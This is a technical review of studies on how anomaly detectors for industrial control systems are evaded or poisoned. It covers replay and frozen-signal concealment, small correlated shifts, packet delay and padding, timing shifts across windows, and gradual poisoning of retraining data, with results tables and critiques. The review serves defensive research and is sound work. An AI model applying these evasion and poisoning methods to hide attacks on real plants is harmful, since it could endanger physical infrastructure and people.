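Erba and Tippenhauer concede that a human operator would easily spot their signals, which is surely true of a tank level that jumps across its range every second. The gradient check that Wolsing and colleagues later built would probably catch it too. Random noise is therefore a poor way to attack a plant but a useful test, because a detector that fails to flag it has not learned how fast a level can change.

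A frozen value is harder to notice than noise, because many readings in a plant stay constant for long periods. A full replay defeated all four detectors and also looks normal to people. The operator is therefore a good defense against the noise but a weaker one against the other signals. Operators also can't watch every reading, which is part of the reason plants install detectors.

The tests were also narrow because PASAD and the autoregressive model each monitored a single sensor, which the attacker controlled. In a plant, other copies of the detector would monitor other sensors and might raise an alarm about the disruption. The pressure sensor in the autoregressive test revealed 8 of the 14 BATADAL attacks on its own, more than any other sensor, so a different sensor would have given a lower starting recall.

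Crude signals also require control of many more readings than signals tailored to the detector. On SWaT, replay changed an average of 28 of the 51 variables at each step to hide attacks from the rule-learning detector. An attacker with full knowledge of that detector needed to change only about three for practically the same result.

### Later detectors and harder tests

*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022), a revised version of the study, replaced the averages and the noise with signals each meant to break one property. A partial replay breaks spatial consistency, and a replay with the readings in random order breaks temporal consistency. A frozen signal, which repeats the last values from before the attack, breaks the statistical property because it has no spread. It needs the weakest attacker,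 because some receivers keep the last value when a connection fails.

They dropped the support vector machine and added three autoencoders. One uses only the current readings, while the recurrent and convolutional ones also use the preceding readings. The table shows recall on BATADAL when the attacker falsified everything the detector monitored.

| Detector | No concealment | Replay in random order | Frozen |
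|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Rule-learning detector | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, single moment | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, recurrent | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No detector passed every test. The recurrent autoencoder came closest because it also detected partial replay, but it missed almost all frozen signals. Erba and Tippenhauer count the rule-learning detector as resistant to replay in random order, which is generous because it lost two thirds of its recall.

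PASAD did better against frozen signals than against constant ones because the earlier constant was the sensor's average, whereas a frozen signal stays at whatever the reading was when it froze. A level frozen *a* mm away from the average can add up to 5,000*a*² to PASAD's distance D. With the SWaT threshold, about 25 mm is therefore enough to raise an alarm once the frozen values fill the window. PASAD's recall on SWaT was slightly higher with a frozen signal, at 0.68, than with no concealment, at 0.64.

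Erba and Tippenhauer then built a detector that did pass. It combines a state-space model learned from data with a check on how much each sensor has varied recently. On BATADAL, crude concealment made attacks easier for it to find, raising its recall from 0.61 to 1.00 for both frozen signals and replay in random order, with a false positive rate of 0.01. It also detected partial replay, though less well once the attacker controlled 30 or more of the 43 variables. But its designers already knew which signals it would face. On SWaT, Erba tested the state-space model without the check on variation, and frozen signals cut its recall from 0.69 to 0.07.

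The two parts also show that the tests overlap. The state-space model alone detected 91% of the frozen data on BATADAL, even though a frozen signal is supposed to break only the statistical property. If the tank level doesn't move while a pump is running, the signal violates the physics too. A miss therefore reliably shows that a detector has a gap, but it doesn't always show which property is responsible.

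A full replay breaks none of the three properties once it is under way, so a detector needs to check for something the recording doesn't contain. *Time Constant* (2024) presents a detector that recognises actuators by how long they and the process take to respond. It adds a delay as a watermark, which an old recording would lack. In the experiments, it detected replay when the delay was longer than 35 seconds, but some processes may not tolerate a delay that long.

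SWaT's attackers seldom concealed anything, so high scores on the original recordings cannot show whether other recent detectors would pass. Researchers have begun to extend the test data. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) generated 117,960 attacks from patterns, compared with the 36 that people designed by hand for SWaT. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes scenarios that falsify SWaT's stage 3 tank level and also replay the valve, pump and flow readings that the attack would affect. These scenarios are a harder test than replaying a few readings, because the attacker also falsifies the readings most likely to contradict the tank level. In some of the scenarios, the supervisory system's records look normal while the records at the controllers still show the attack.

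## Does an attack on one detector work on another?

Many of the strongest evasion results came from attackers who had a copy of the plant's detector. A real intruder would rarely have one, because a plant trains its detector on its own data and has no reason to publish the settings. The intruder would have to prepare false data against another detector and hope that the plant's detector misses it too. Researchers say an attack transfers if it also evades the second detector. If attacks transfer well, keeping a detector's design secret gives a plant little protection.

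### Detectors that learned the same plant

Erba and colleagues tested whether their black-box attack works on more than one detector. The attack uses a neural network to make readings from a disrupted plant resemble normal ones. They used it against an autoencoder, then tried it unchanged on a recurrent and a convolutional network, which they had rebuilt from published descriptions and trained on data from BATADAL's simulated water network. On unaltered readings, these two detectors had recalls of 0.63 and 0.67, with a false positive rate of 0.01.

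The method lowered recall for both the convolutional and the recurrent network. It hid attacks from the convolutional network about as well as from the autoencoder, and from the recurrent network even better. Replay again worked only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 readings.

This result is less surprising given that the attacker's network and all three detectors learned from the same simulated plant, and that all three detectors raise an alarm on the same quantity, the mean squared error. The experiment therefore shows that changing the type of neural network is a weak defence, but it does not show that the method would evade a detector that checks something else.

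### Fourteen detectors and a shift of 1%

In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of designs, attacking 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Some learn from labelled attacks and others only from normal operation. Most receive four consecutive readings at a time, often summarised by their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation.

The attacker in the study can alter sensor readings but not actuator states. This attacker doesn't know the detector's design, but can submit altered data and see whether they raise an alarm. Ghosh and colleagues' own method adds a constant shift to each sensor for a batch of 60 readings on SWaT, or eight on BATADAL. The size of the shift for sensor j is

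εⱼ = α (max xⱼ − min xⱼ)

with α set to 0.01. For a tank level that ranges from 500 to 800 mm, this comes to 3 mm. Sensors that normally rise together shift in the same direction, and sensors that normally move in opposite directions shift apart. The method tries several such combinations on the detector and keeps the one that causes the most wrong answers.

The altered values must stay within each sensor's valid range, and the shift δ must not change too fast:

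‖δ(t+1) − δ(t)‖ < 2τ

where τ sets the limit. A constant shift satisfies this within a batch, although it can still change abruptly when the next batch begins. Ghosh and colleagues didn't model the plant's physics and used correlations as a substitute. That is a looser requirement than the exact sums in Li and colleagues' power grid, since two readings can rise together without obeying any equation.

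The table shows the results. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the published accuracy A and recall R. If p is the share of attack data, about 12% on SWaT and 10% on BATADAL, the share of normal data that the detector flags is

f = 1 − (A − pR) / (1 − p)

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normal data flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
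| **SWaT** | | | | | |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.85 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 43% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.69 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Decision tree | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 100% |
| Feed-forward network with smoothing filter | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0 | 100% |
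| Recurrent network | 0.70 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 100% |
| **BATADAL** | | | | | |
| Decision tree | 0.51 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Kernel regression | 0.63 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 75% |

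Ten of the 14 detectors missed practically every attack after the alteration. An accuracy of 0 means that every answer was wrong, so the detector also raised an alarm throughout normal operation. This happened because the attacker altered the normal data too, to flood the operators with false alarms. As in Jia and colleagues' study, the fall in accuracy therefore exaggerates how well the method hides attacks.

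Ghosh and colleagues single out the support vector machine and the feed-forward network as having kept some robustness. The support vector machine ended with a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.1214, almost exactly the share of attack data in SWaT. A detector that flags everything gets these scores. The altered readings hid no attacks from it, but operators could no longer learn anything from its alarm. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted its training data, which would fit this behaviour if it labels anything unfamiliar as an attack. A sensor that drifted by 1% might then set off the same permanent alarm without any attacker.

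The evidence of robustness is stronger for the feed-forward network. Its recall rose from 0.85 to 0.98, so the method failed to hide attacks from it, but its false positive rate also rose, from about 0.5% to 37%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the filter that smooths the network's input may have weakened the alterations.

It is odd that a 1% shift could reverse every answer of a random forest that had been right 98% of the time. The forest must have drawn its boundaries extremely close to the recorded values. The labelled attacks on SWaT all come from one four-day recording, so a classifier can score well by memorising it, and a small change is then enough to produce values it has not memorised. The result may therefore reflect how these classifiers were fitted more than what an intruder could do to a carefully tested detector.

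### What "black box" means in this study

The attacker in *FEVA-ICS* can't see inside the detector but can query it without limit. SWaT has 25 sensors, so the method needs roughly 25 queries for each minute of data. Erba and colleagues ruled out such queries because a detector in a running plant receives each minute of data only once, and failed attempts could raise the alarm. *FEVA-ICS* also uses the true label of each moment to decide whether the detector's answer is wrong.

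The results in the table therefore apply to an attacker who can experiment on a copy of the detector in private, for example after stealing it. They show how fragile the detectors are, but not that an outsider could find the right shift.

Ghosh and colleagues' second approach needs fewer queries. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data and the detector's outputs, uses the surrogate to prepare the alterations, and then applies them to the real detector. The researchers tried up to three neural networks as surrogates for each detector and stopped at the first that matched the detector's output more than 95% of the time. The simplest network was enough for nine of the 14 detectors. The best surrogate for the decision tree on BATADAL matched its output only 78% of the time.

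A surrogate that closely imitated a detector didn't always produce effective attacks on it. The surrogate for SWaT's random forest agreed with the forest on 98% of the data, but alterations prepared on that surrogate only reduced the forest's recall from 0.98 to about 0.71. The method that queried the forest directly reduced recall to 0.

The surrogate attacks could change attack data by only 0.001 on the rescaled readings, but this limit probably doesn't explain the gap. When Ghosh and colleagues raised it to 0.1, the attacks did no better, with recall between 0.71 and 0.79. Two models can agree on nearly all recorded data and still react differently to data that neither has seen.

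### The four transfer tests

Ghosh and colleagues also took data altered to fool one of the 14 detectors and tested it on another. The table shows the share of altered data that fooled the second detector. The gradient method calculates which direction of change increases a model's error.

| Prepared on | Tried on | Gradient method | Query method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, SWaT | Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 |
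| Decision tree, SWaT | Convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nearest neighbours, BATADAL | Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree, BATADAL | Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Three of the four rates for the query method look high, but each counts both hidden attacks and false alarms. Normal data make up about 88% of SWaT's attack file, so a rate of 0.90 could mean that the detector raised false alarms on all the normal data and missed about a fifth of the attack data. The rate of 0.74 on BATADAL could consist entirely of false alarms. These rates show that the alterations cause errors in other detectors, but they don't show how many attacks an intruder could hide.

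Ghosh and colleagues base their main reservation about transfer on the test with a rate of 0.12. The decision tree uses four consecutive readings, while the convolutional network uses a single moment. They conclude that attacks often fail to transfer between detectors that treat time differently, so an attacker needs to estimate how many readings the detector considers at once. Defenders could take advantage of this by running two detectors with different time windows.

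That conclusion is doubtful because both methods had an error rate of exactly 0.1214, again the share of attack data in SWaT. If the alterations had had no effect, the convolutional network would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the data, as it was before. It would have an error rate of 12.14% if it labeled everything "normal". In that case, the alterations would have hidden every attack without causing any false alarms. Checking this would require separate error rates for attack data and normal data, which can't be worked out from the published rate.

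Erba and colleagues' results also suggest that a difference in time windows may not stop an attack. Their network produces false readings for one moment at a time, yet these evaded a recurrent detector that considers eight time steps and a convolutional one that considers two. The two studies' methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but together they give little reason to rely on different time windows as a defence. In all three of Ghosh and colleagues' more successful tests, both detectors used windows of the same length, so these tests provide little evidence about the effect of different windows.

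Two of the 14 detectors had adversarial training, meaning their training data included altered examples. This didn't help naive Bayes, whose recall still fell to 0 and which raised more false alarms on normal data than it did without the training. The decision tree on BATADAL kept a recall of 0.37 instead of 0, but it also flagged about three quarters of the normal data. The tree's scores before the attack also don't quite match the dataset, since they imply that about 7% of the data were attacks, when the true share is 10%.

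### Classifiers that learn from labelled attacks

Most of the earlier studies in this report attacked detectors trained on normal operation. Classifiers trained on labelled attacks have a different weakness. An attacker only has to move an attack across the boundary the classifier has learned, and the altered attack need not closely resemble normal operation.

In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Anthi, Williams and colleagues tested whether an attack on one detector works on another, using the power dataset from Mississippi State University. The data come from a small grid with two generators and four relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. Each sample has 128 values. Four measurement units supply 116 of them, such as voltages, currents and frequencies, and the other 12 come from logs and security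 alerts.

The attacker has the training data and knows which values the classifier uses, but doesn't know what type of classifier it is. The attacker alters the values that most influence a model's output. These changes reduced the performance of a random forest by 6 percentage points and that of a decision tree by 11.

The larger losses that other publications sometimes cite, of 16 and 20 points, come from Anthi and colleagues' 2020 preprint, which used the same dataset and method. For the journal version, they balanced the numbers of normal and attack samples in the training data and changed the mix in the test data. These changes may explain the difference, which would mean that such results depend heavily on the composition of the data. Both versions split the samples at random, so the scores before the attack were probably too high as well.

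In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) used the same dataset but gave the attacker less information. The defender trained a detector on one half of the data, and the attacker, an insider who listens to the network, trained a surrogate model on the other half. The attacker still knew which values the detector uses. One attack method changed values by up to a set amount, ε, and the other changed only the most influential values. The table shows the detector's accuracy.

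| Classifier | Unaltered | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.45 | Most influential values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct each other's errors) | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

The alterations clearly transferred from the attacker's models to the defender's, and accuracy probably understates the effect. Half of the samples were attacks, and only those appear to have been altered. If so, the random forest's 21-point fall in accuracy means that the share of attacks it detected fell by about 41 points. Naive Bayes was barely better than chance even before the alterations.

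The altered data might not pass as genuine in a real grid. Mutua and colleagues give an example in which the strongest alteration raises the frequencies reported by the four measurement units from 59.984–59.988 Hz to 62.4–62.7 Hz. They take this as evidence that the undetected attack could damage the system, because a grid that should run at 60 Hz has problems above 60.3 Hz.

A false reading of 62 Hz doesn't change the grid's actual frequency. It could cause harm if a relay or an operator acted on it, but a simple range check would catch it. Even the mildest alteration in the example left the four readings 0.4 Hz apart, about a hundred times the original difference. Connected parts of a grid normally run at nearly the same frequency, so comparing the four units would reveal the falsification that the classifier missed.

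### Delayed and padded packets

An attacker who alters a table of values must have access to the data just before they enter the classifier. An intruder who controls one machine on the network can change only the packets that machine sends. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026) therefore altered packets sent over Modbus, a common industrial protocol without authentication, and then calculated what the detector would receive.

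The experiments used recorded traffic from a simulated electrical substation. The attacker was on an outside device, an operator's station, or a field device that controls equipment, and could delay packets, pad them with empty bytes, or both. This attacker didn't know the classifier's settings and never saw its output. The table shows recall for two of the three classifiers when the attacker altered every malicious packet.

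| Attacker's machine | Classifier | Unaltered | Delayed | Padded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside device | Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outside device | Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Operator's station | Random forest | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Operator's station | Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Field device | Random forest | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
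| Field device | Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Across all classifiers and variants, recall was below 0.5 in 31 of 45 cases. Nobody had tailored the delays or padding to a particular classifier, so in this respect the attack is more general than one prepared on a surrogate. Recall was probably low because the classifiers had learned the exact size and timing of the malicious packets in the recording. Kus and colleagues found a similar dependence on signatures when they left types of attack out of the training data.

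However, an attacker would find it hard to predict which alteration works. Delays did not help the outside device evade detection, but they hid most of the traffic sent by the other two machines. Combining delays with padding was often less effective than using one alone. On the operator's station, the random forest's recall was 0.22 with delays alone but returned to 0.82 when the attacker also padded the packets. An intruder who can't see the detector's output would not know whether an alteration had hidden the traffic.

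To keep the altered packets valid, Galli and colleagues preserved the order of messages, respected the protocol's maximum length and corrected the length fields. These checks cover only the form of a message, and the researchers never sent the altered packets to a working device. A delayed command would probably still work unless its timing matters. A padded command is less certain to work, because a strict controller might reject the extra bytes or interpret them as additional values. An attacker on a live network would also have to predict when the next packet is due, whereas a recording already shows this. The regular timing of industrial traffic would make the prediction easier.

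### Moving packets between time windows

In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) changed only the timing of packets. Many network-based detectors divide traffic into short windows and calculate a few statistics for each. The detector in this study used two-second windows and five statistics: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the time covered, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. If a packet moves from just before a window boundary to just after it, the statistics of both windows change, although the traffic is practically the same. Ennaji and colleagues call the resulting distorted picture a "phantom state".

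The attacker controls the timing of the malicious traffic and needs neither queries nor a surrogate model. Ennaji and colleagues tested 14 attack categories from two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, which cover industrial devices and other connected equipment. The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when the attacker could shift packets in time by up to one second.

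| Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |

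The same kind of attack can be easy to hide in one dataset and impossible to hide in the other. The denial-of-service attacks in DataSense send few packets and keep connections open for a long time, so moving a handful of packets can change a window completely. Sometimes this leaves the window empty, so the detector has nothing to classify and the study counts the window as evaded. Empty windows therefore account for part of the high success rates, and a detector that checked for gaps might catch some of these attacks.

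The results for ransomware and reconnaissance also depend heavily on the classifier. The same change in timing hid 41% of the ransomware windows from the neural network but only 6% from the random forest. The neural network was already worse at detecting ransomware before the change, so Ennaji and colleagues don't treat the ranking of the classifiers as established.

This alteration is the most likely in this section to leave the attack working, because the packets keep their contents and order. It only applies to traffic with several packets. Ennaji and colleagues required at least three per flow, and excluded two categories with too few suitable flows. A single false command to a valve might not involve enough packets.

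Larger shifts in packet timing hid more, but the shifts themselves were easier to detect. In tests on the backdoor traffic, a monitor that looks for drifting clocks missed 92% of the altered traffic when packets could move by up to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when they could move by up to one second.

Ennaji and colleagues ran an attack that repeatedly queries the random forest. It hid more of the backdoor traffic than the timing changes did, but needed a total of 29,120 queries for that category. Another category needed ten queries, and a third needed 328,870. The attack also changed the traffic statistics directly, without checking whether real traffic could produce the new values.

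## What happens when the training data are corrupted?

An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need to evade the detector later, because the detector has learned to treat the attack as normal. This can also happen by accident, for example when an archive of "normal" operation includes an attack that nobody labelled. Both are unlikely if a plant trains its detector once on a carefully checked recording, but that detector will become less accurate as the plant ages.

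### Why detectors need new data

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, took the residuals of five published detectors on SWaT and set each alarm threshold so that 1% of the training data exceeded it. In the attack recording, four of the five flagged 78% to 80% of the normal data. Only GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, stayed close to the intended rate, at 1.3%.

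Updating the detector can repair this. Shi and colleagues left the detectors themselves unchanged and updated only the description of their normal residuals. They scored each moment by

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where r holds the current residuals, μ their normal average and Σ their normal covariance, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. An update recalculates μ and Σ every hour from a 12-hour window that ends one hour earlier. On WADI, updates that paused during frequent alarms raised the area under the ROC curve for GDN, a graph neural network, from 0.450 to 0.785. Guessing would give 0.5.

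On SWaT, the same procedure often did harm, although nobody had poisoned the data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Detector | Never updated | Updated every hour | Updates paused during frequent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

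The cause is largely SWaT's 10-hour attack. By the time it ended, about nine of the twelve hours of data that defined "normal" came from the attack. GeCo, which hadn't needed an update, lost the most. Its recall fell from 69% to 5% even with pauses.

Pausing updates works only if the attack causes enough alarms. The rule skipped an update when a limit had been exceeded for more than a fifth of the previous hour, but that limit also came from recent data. The pauses made no difference for TranAD and GeCo, presumably because the rule rarely applied. A patient attacker would try to stay below such a limit.

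### Poisoning in small steps

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who corrupts the data used to retrain a detector. In their SWaT experiments, the attacker controls one sensor, and the controller and the detector receive the same false readings. Many evasion studies give the attacker more control, allowing them to send the detector a separate set of values. However, the attacker here knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. For example, the attacker might aim to report a low level for a full tank, so that the controller keeps filling it, without raising an alarm.

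The detector is an autoencoder that raises an alarm when

min over the window ( max over the variables |x̂ − x| ) > τ

where x is a reading and x̂ its reproduction. In other words, at least one variable must be off by more than τ at every step of a short window. The researchers rescaled each variable to a range of width 1 and usually set τ to 0.2. For a tank level that normally ranges from 500 to 800 mm, that allows an error of 60 mm.

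The shift must be gradual because the detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm. A false level 200 mm from the expected one would trigger an alarm and never enter the training data. A false level 50 mm off might enter it, and if retraining then moves the expected level by 20 mm, the next false level can be 70 mm from the original expected level. The attacker also can't move the expected level too far, or the detector would start to raise alarms on genuine readings.

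The table shows how many poisoning samples the simpler of two methods needed to hide seven SWaT attacks that each falsified a tank level. The last four columns give how many consecutive time steps the detector reproduces together.

| False level | τ | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, rising slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage 1, suddenly high | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
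| Stage 1, suddenly low | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Stage 3, suddenly high (first attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Stage 3, suddenly high (second attack) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Stage 3, falling slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Stage 4, suddenly low | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

Even these few poisoning samples could take a long time to inject, because each one spans at least one full cycle of the signal and the detector retrained after each one. If a plant retrained its detector weekly, 11 samples would take 11 weeks. In that time, the plant's own drift could undo the effect, or an operator could notice the poisoning. With artificial signals, some attacks needed more than 100 samples, although the original training data contained only ten.

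The usual detection threshold, τ, also made attacks easier. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower it to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so the usual setting was four times as high as necessary. At 0.1, many attacks needed more samples or failed.

### How the frog came to boil

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). They tried to poison an autoencoder so that it would miss each of ten SWaT attacks. They succeeded with only three, and only after making those attacks smaller. A fourth, also made smaller, stayed below the detection threshold without any poisoning. When they added two related variables to the detector, the poisoning no longer worked for the first three, and halving the threshold let it detect the fourth. They concluded that the detector was resilient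 to all ten.

For two attacks on the stage 1 tank, poisoning failed in the 2020 paper but succeeded with one or two samples in the 2021 paper, although the detectors monitored the same four variables, with the same threshold and two time steps. The 2021 paper doesn't discuss this reversal, and a better method can't explain it, since both papers use the same two basic algorithms.

The attack data probably made the difference. In 2020, the researchers used SWaT's recorded attacks, some of which put the reported level far outside the normal range. In one, the false level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest training value was 1. The recordings don't contain the true levels during an attack, so in 2021 the researchers applied similar falsifications to normal data. The largest change then equaled the width of the normal range. They also left out three attacks on pressure and flow sensors that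 they had failed to hide in 2020.

Their experiments with artificial signals support this explanation. In the 2021 paper, poisoning could hide a change of up to 0.9 if the false values stayed within the signal's normal range, but at most 0.5 if they went beyond it. Part of this difference arises because the network's output couldn't go higher. The later results therefore show that poisoning can make this detector accept a plausible reading at the wrong time, which is enough to overflow a tank, but not that it can make the detector accept any reading.

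### When the plant reacts to the poison

All these experiments altered recorded data, so a false level reading had no effect on the valves and pumps. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, repeated them on recorded data from BATADAL and WADI with similar results. They then moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used chemical plant simulation in which the controllers respond to each false reading.

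The attacker wanted to force the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts during each of the four attacks. After 4 to 11 poisoning samples, it raised none during three of the attacks and 71 during the fourth, all immediately before the shutdown and too late to help.

This was much harder than poisoning a recording. The controllers reacted to the poison by changing other readings, which could trigger an alarm. The poison also made the plant less stable. After four poisoned samples, attacks caused shutdowns more often and at smaller sizes than before, so the poisoning could shut down the plant before the intended attack. To avoid this, the attacker needed one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. The shutdown models used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases. An intruder would find it very hard to collect such data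 without an accurate simulator of the target plant.

Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test how much the attacker must know about the detector. The poison often still worked when the detector used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. They report success rates of 40% and 28% for two optimisers, based on 32 originally successful attacks. However, their table lists only 16 such attacks, of which 13 still worked with one optimiser and 9 with the other, so the rates should apparently be 81% and 56%.

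Poisoned data prepared for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests on a convolutional network, although it reduced that network's residual by a comparable amount. Erba and colleagues' evasion attack, by contrast, worked on both types of network. Changing the type of network may therefore protect better against poisoning than against evasion, but tests on one convolutional network with artificial signals are weak evidence.

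### Attacks in the archive

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, examined detectors that learn offline from stored data. Attack data can enter such an archive because somebody forgot a label, misaligned the times of an attack or merged the wrong files. An intruder or a software fault could also alter genuine records. The researchers trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and contaminated the training data in three ways:

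- random injection adds randomly chosen attack samples and treats them as normal;
- similarity-targeted injection adds the attack samples closest to the average of the normal data;
- feature noise slightly alters some of the normal samples.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal training samples. The table shows each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its lowest score across the twelve combinations. The lowest score is calculated from the published losses.

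| Detector | How it represents normal operation | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a recurrent network) | reproduces 30 consecutive samples | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | density around the 20 nearest samples | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | angles to the 10 nearest samples | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | reproduces one sample | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
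| One-class support vector machine | one boundary around the data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram scores | how often each variable's values occur | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | eight clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | random trees that separate samples | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | average and covariance, ignoring outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 |

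The smallest amount of contamination caused most of the damage to the best detectors. With 1% random injection, F1 scores fell from 0.88 to 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder, from 0.88 to 0.40 for local outlier factor, from 0.85 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours and from 0.87 to 0.31 for the angle-based detector. In their worst conditions, the last three did no better than a detector that flags everything, which would score 0.22. PCA, the one-class support vector machine, histogram scores and isolation forest never lost more than 0.07 in F1.

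### Why a few samples matter so much to some detectors

The local outlier factor, nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors compare each new sample with a few similar training samples. For the nearest-neighbour detector, five attack samples in the training data are enough to make that kind of attack look normal, no matter how many thousands of genuine samples the data also contain.

The four stable detectors summarise the training data as a whole. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. Adding 1% more samples hardly changes these directions, and it hardly changes a histogram. Each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 random samples, and at 1% contamination two or three of them would be attack samples. The support vector machine's settings allow a small share of its training data to fall outside the boundary.

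The autoencoders are in between. They also learn from all the data, but are flexible enough to learn unusual patterns alongside the common ones. The plain autoencoder's score fell gradually to about 0.57 at 10% random injection.

Even with clean data, these stable methods missed more attacks: isolation forest missed 42% of the attack data and PCA 31%, compared with 14% for local outlier factor. A coarse summary of normal operation is hard to corrupt, but it also misses small departures. PCA is still a good compromise here, and it trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the LSTM autoencoder.

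The other two kinds of contamination did less damage. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder than random injection at low levels, though it severely affected the three neighbour-based detectors at 10%. An attack sample can be close to the overall average and still be far from any real operating state. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, which is unsurprising because its standard deviation was 15% of each variable's own. Altering a tenth of the samples this way increases a variable's overall spread by only about 0.1%. A consistent bias in one sensor might do more harm.

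### How far the comparison carries

The results come from one dataset, and the way Ozbek and colleagues divided it probably exaggerates the damage. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, they split the samples at random, so the injected samples came from the same attacks as the test samples. A 1% budget adds about 2,770 attack samples, or one for every 20 seconds that SWaT was under attack, so many test samples would have a near-copy in the training data labelled as normal. The experiment therefore shows how contamination hides an attack that is already in the archive, but a new kind of attack might still be detected.

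SWaT's 10-hour attack also supplies about two thirds of the randomly injected samples. A detector that learned to classify this attack alone as normal would have a recall of at most about 0.34, which could explain most of the fall in the F1 scores.

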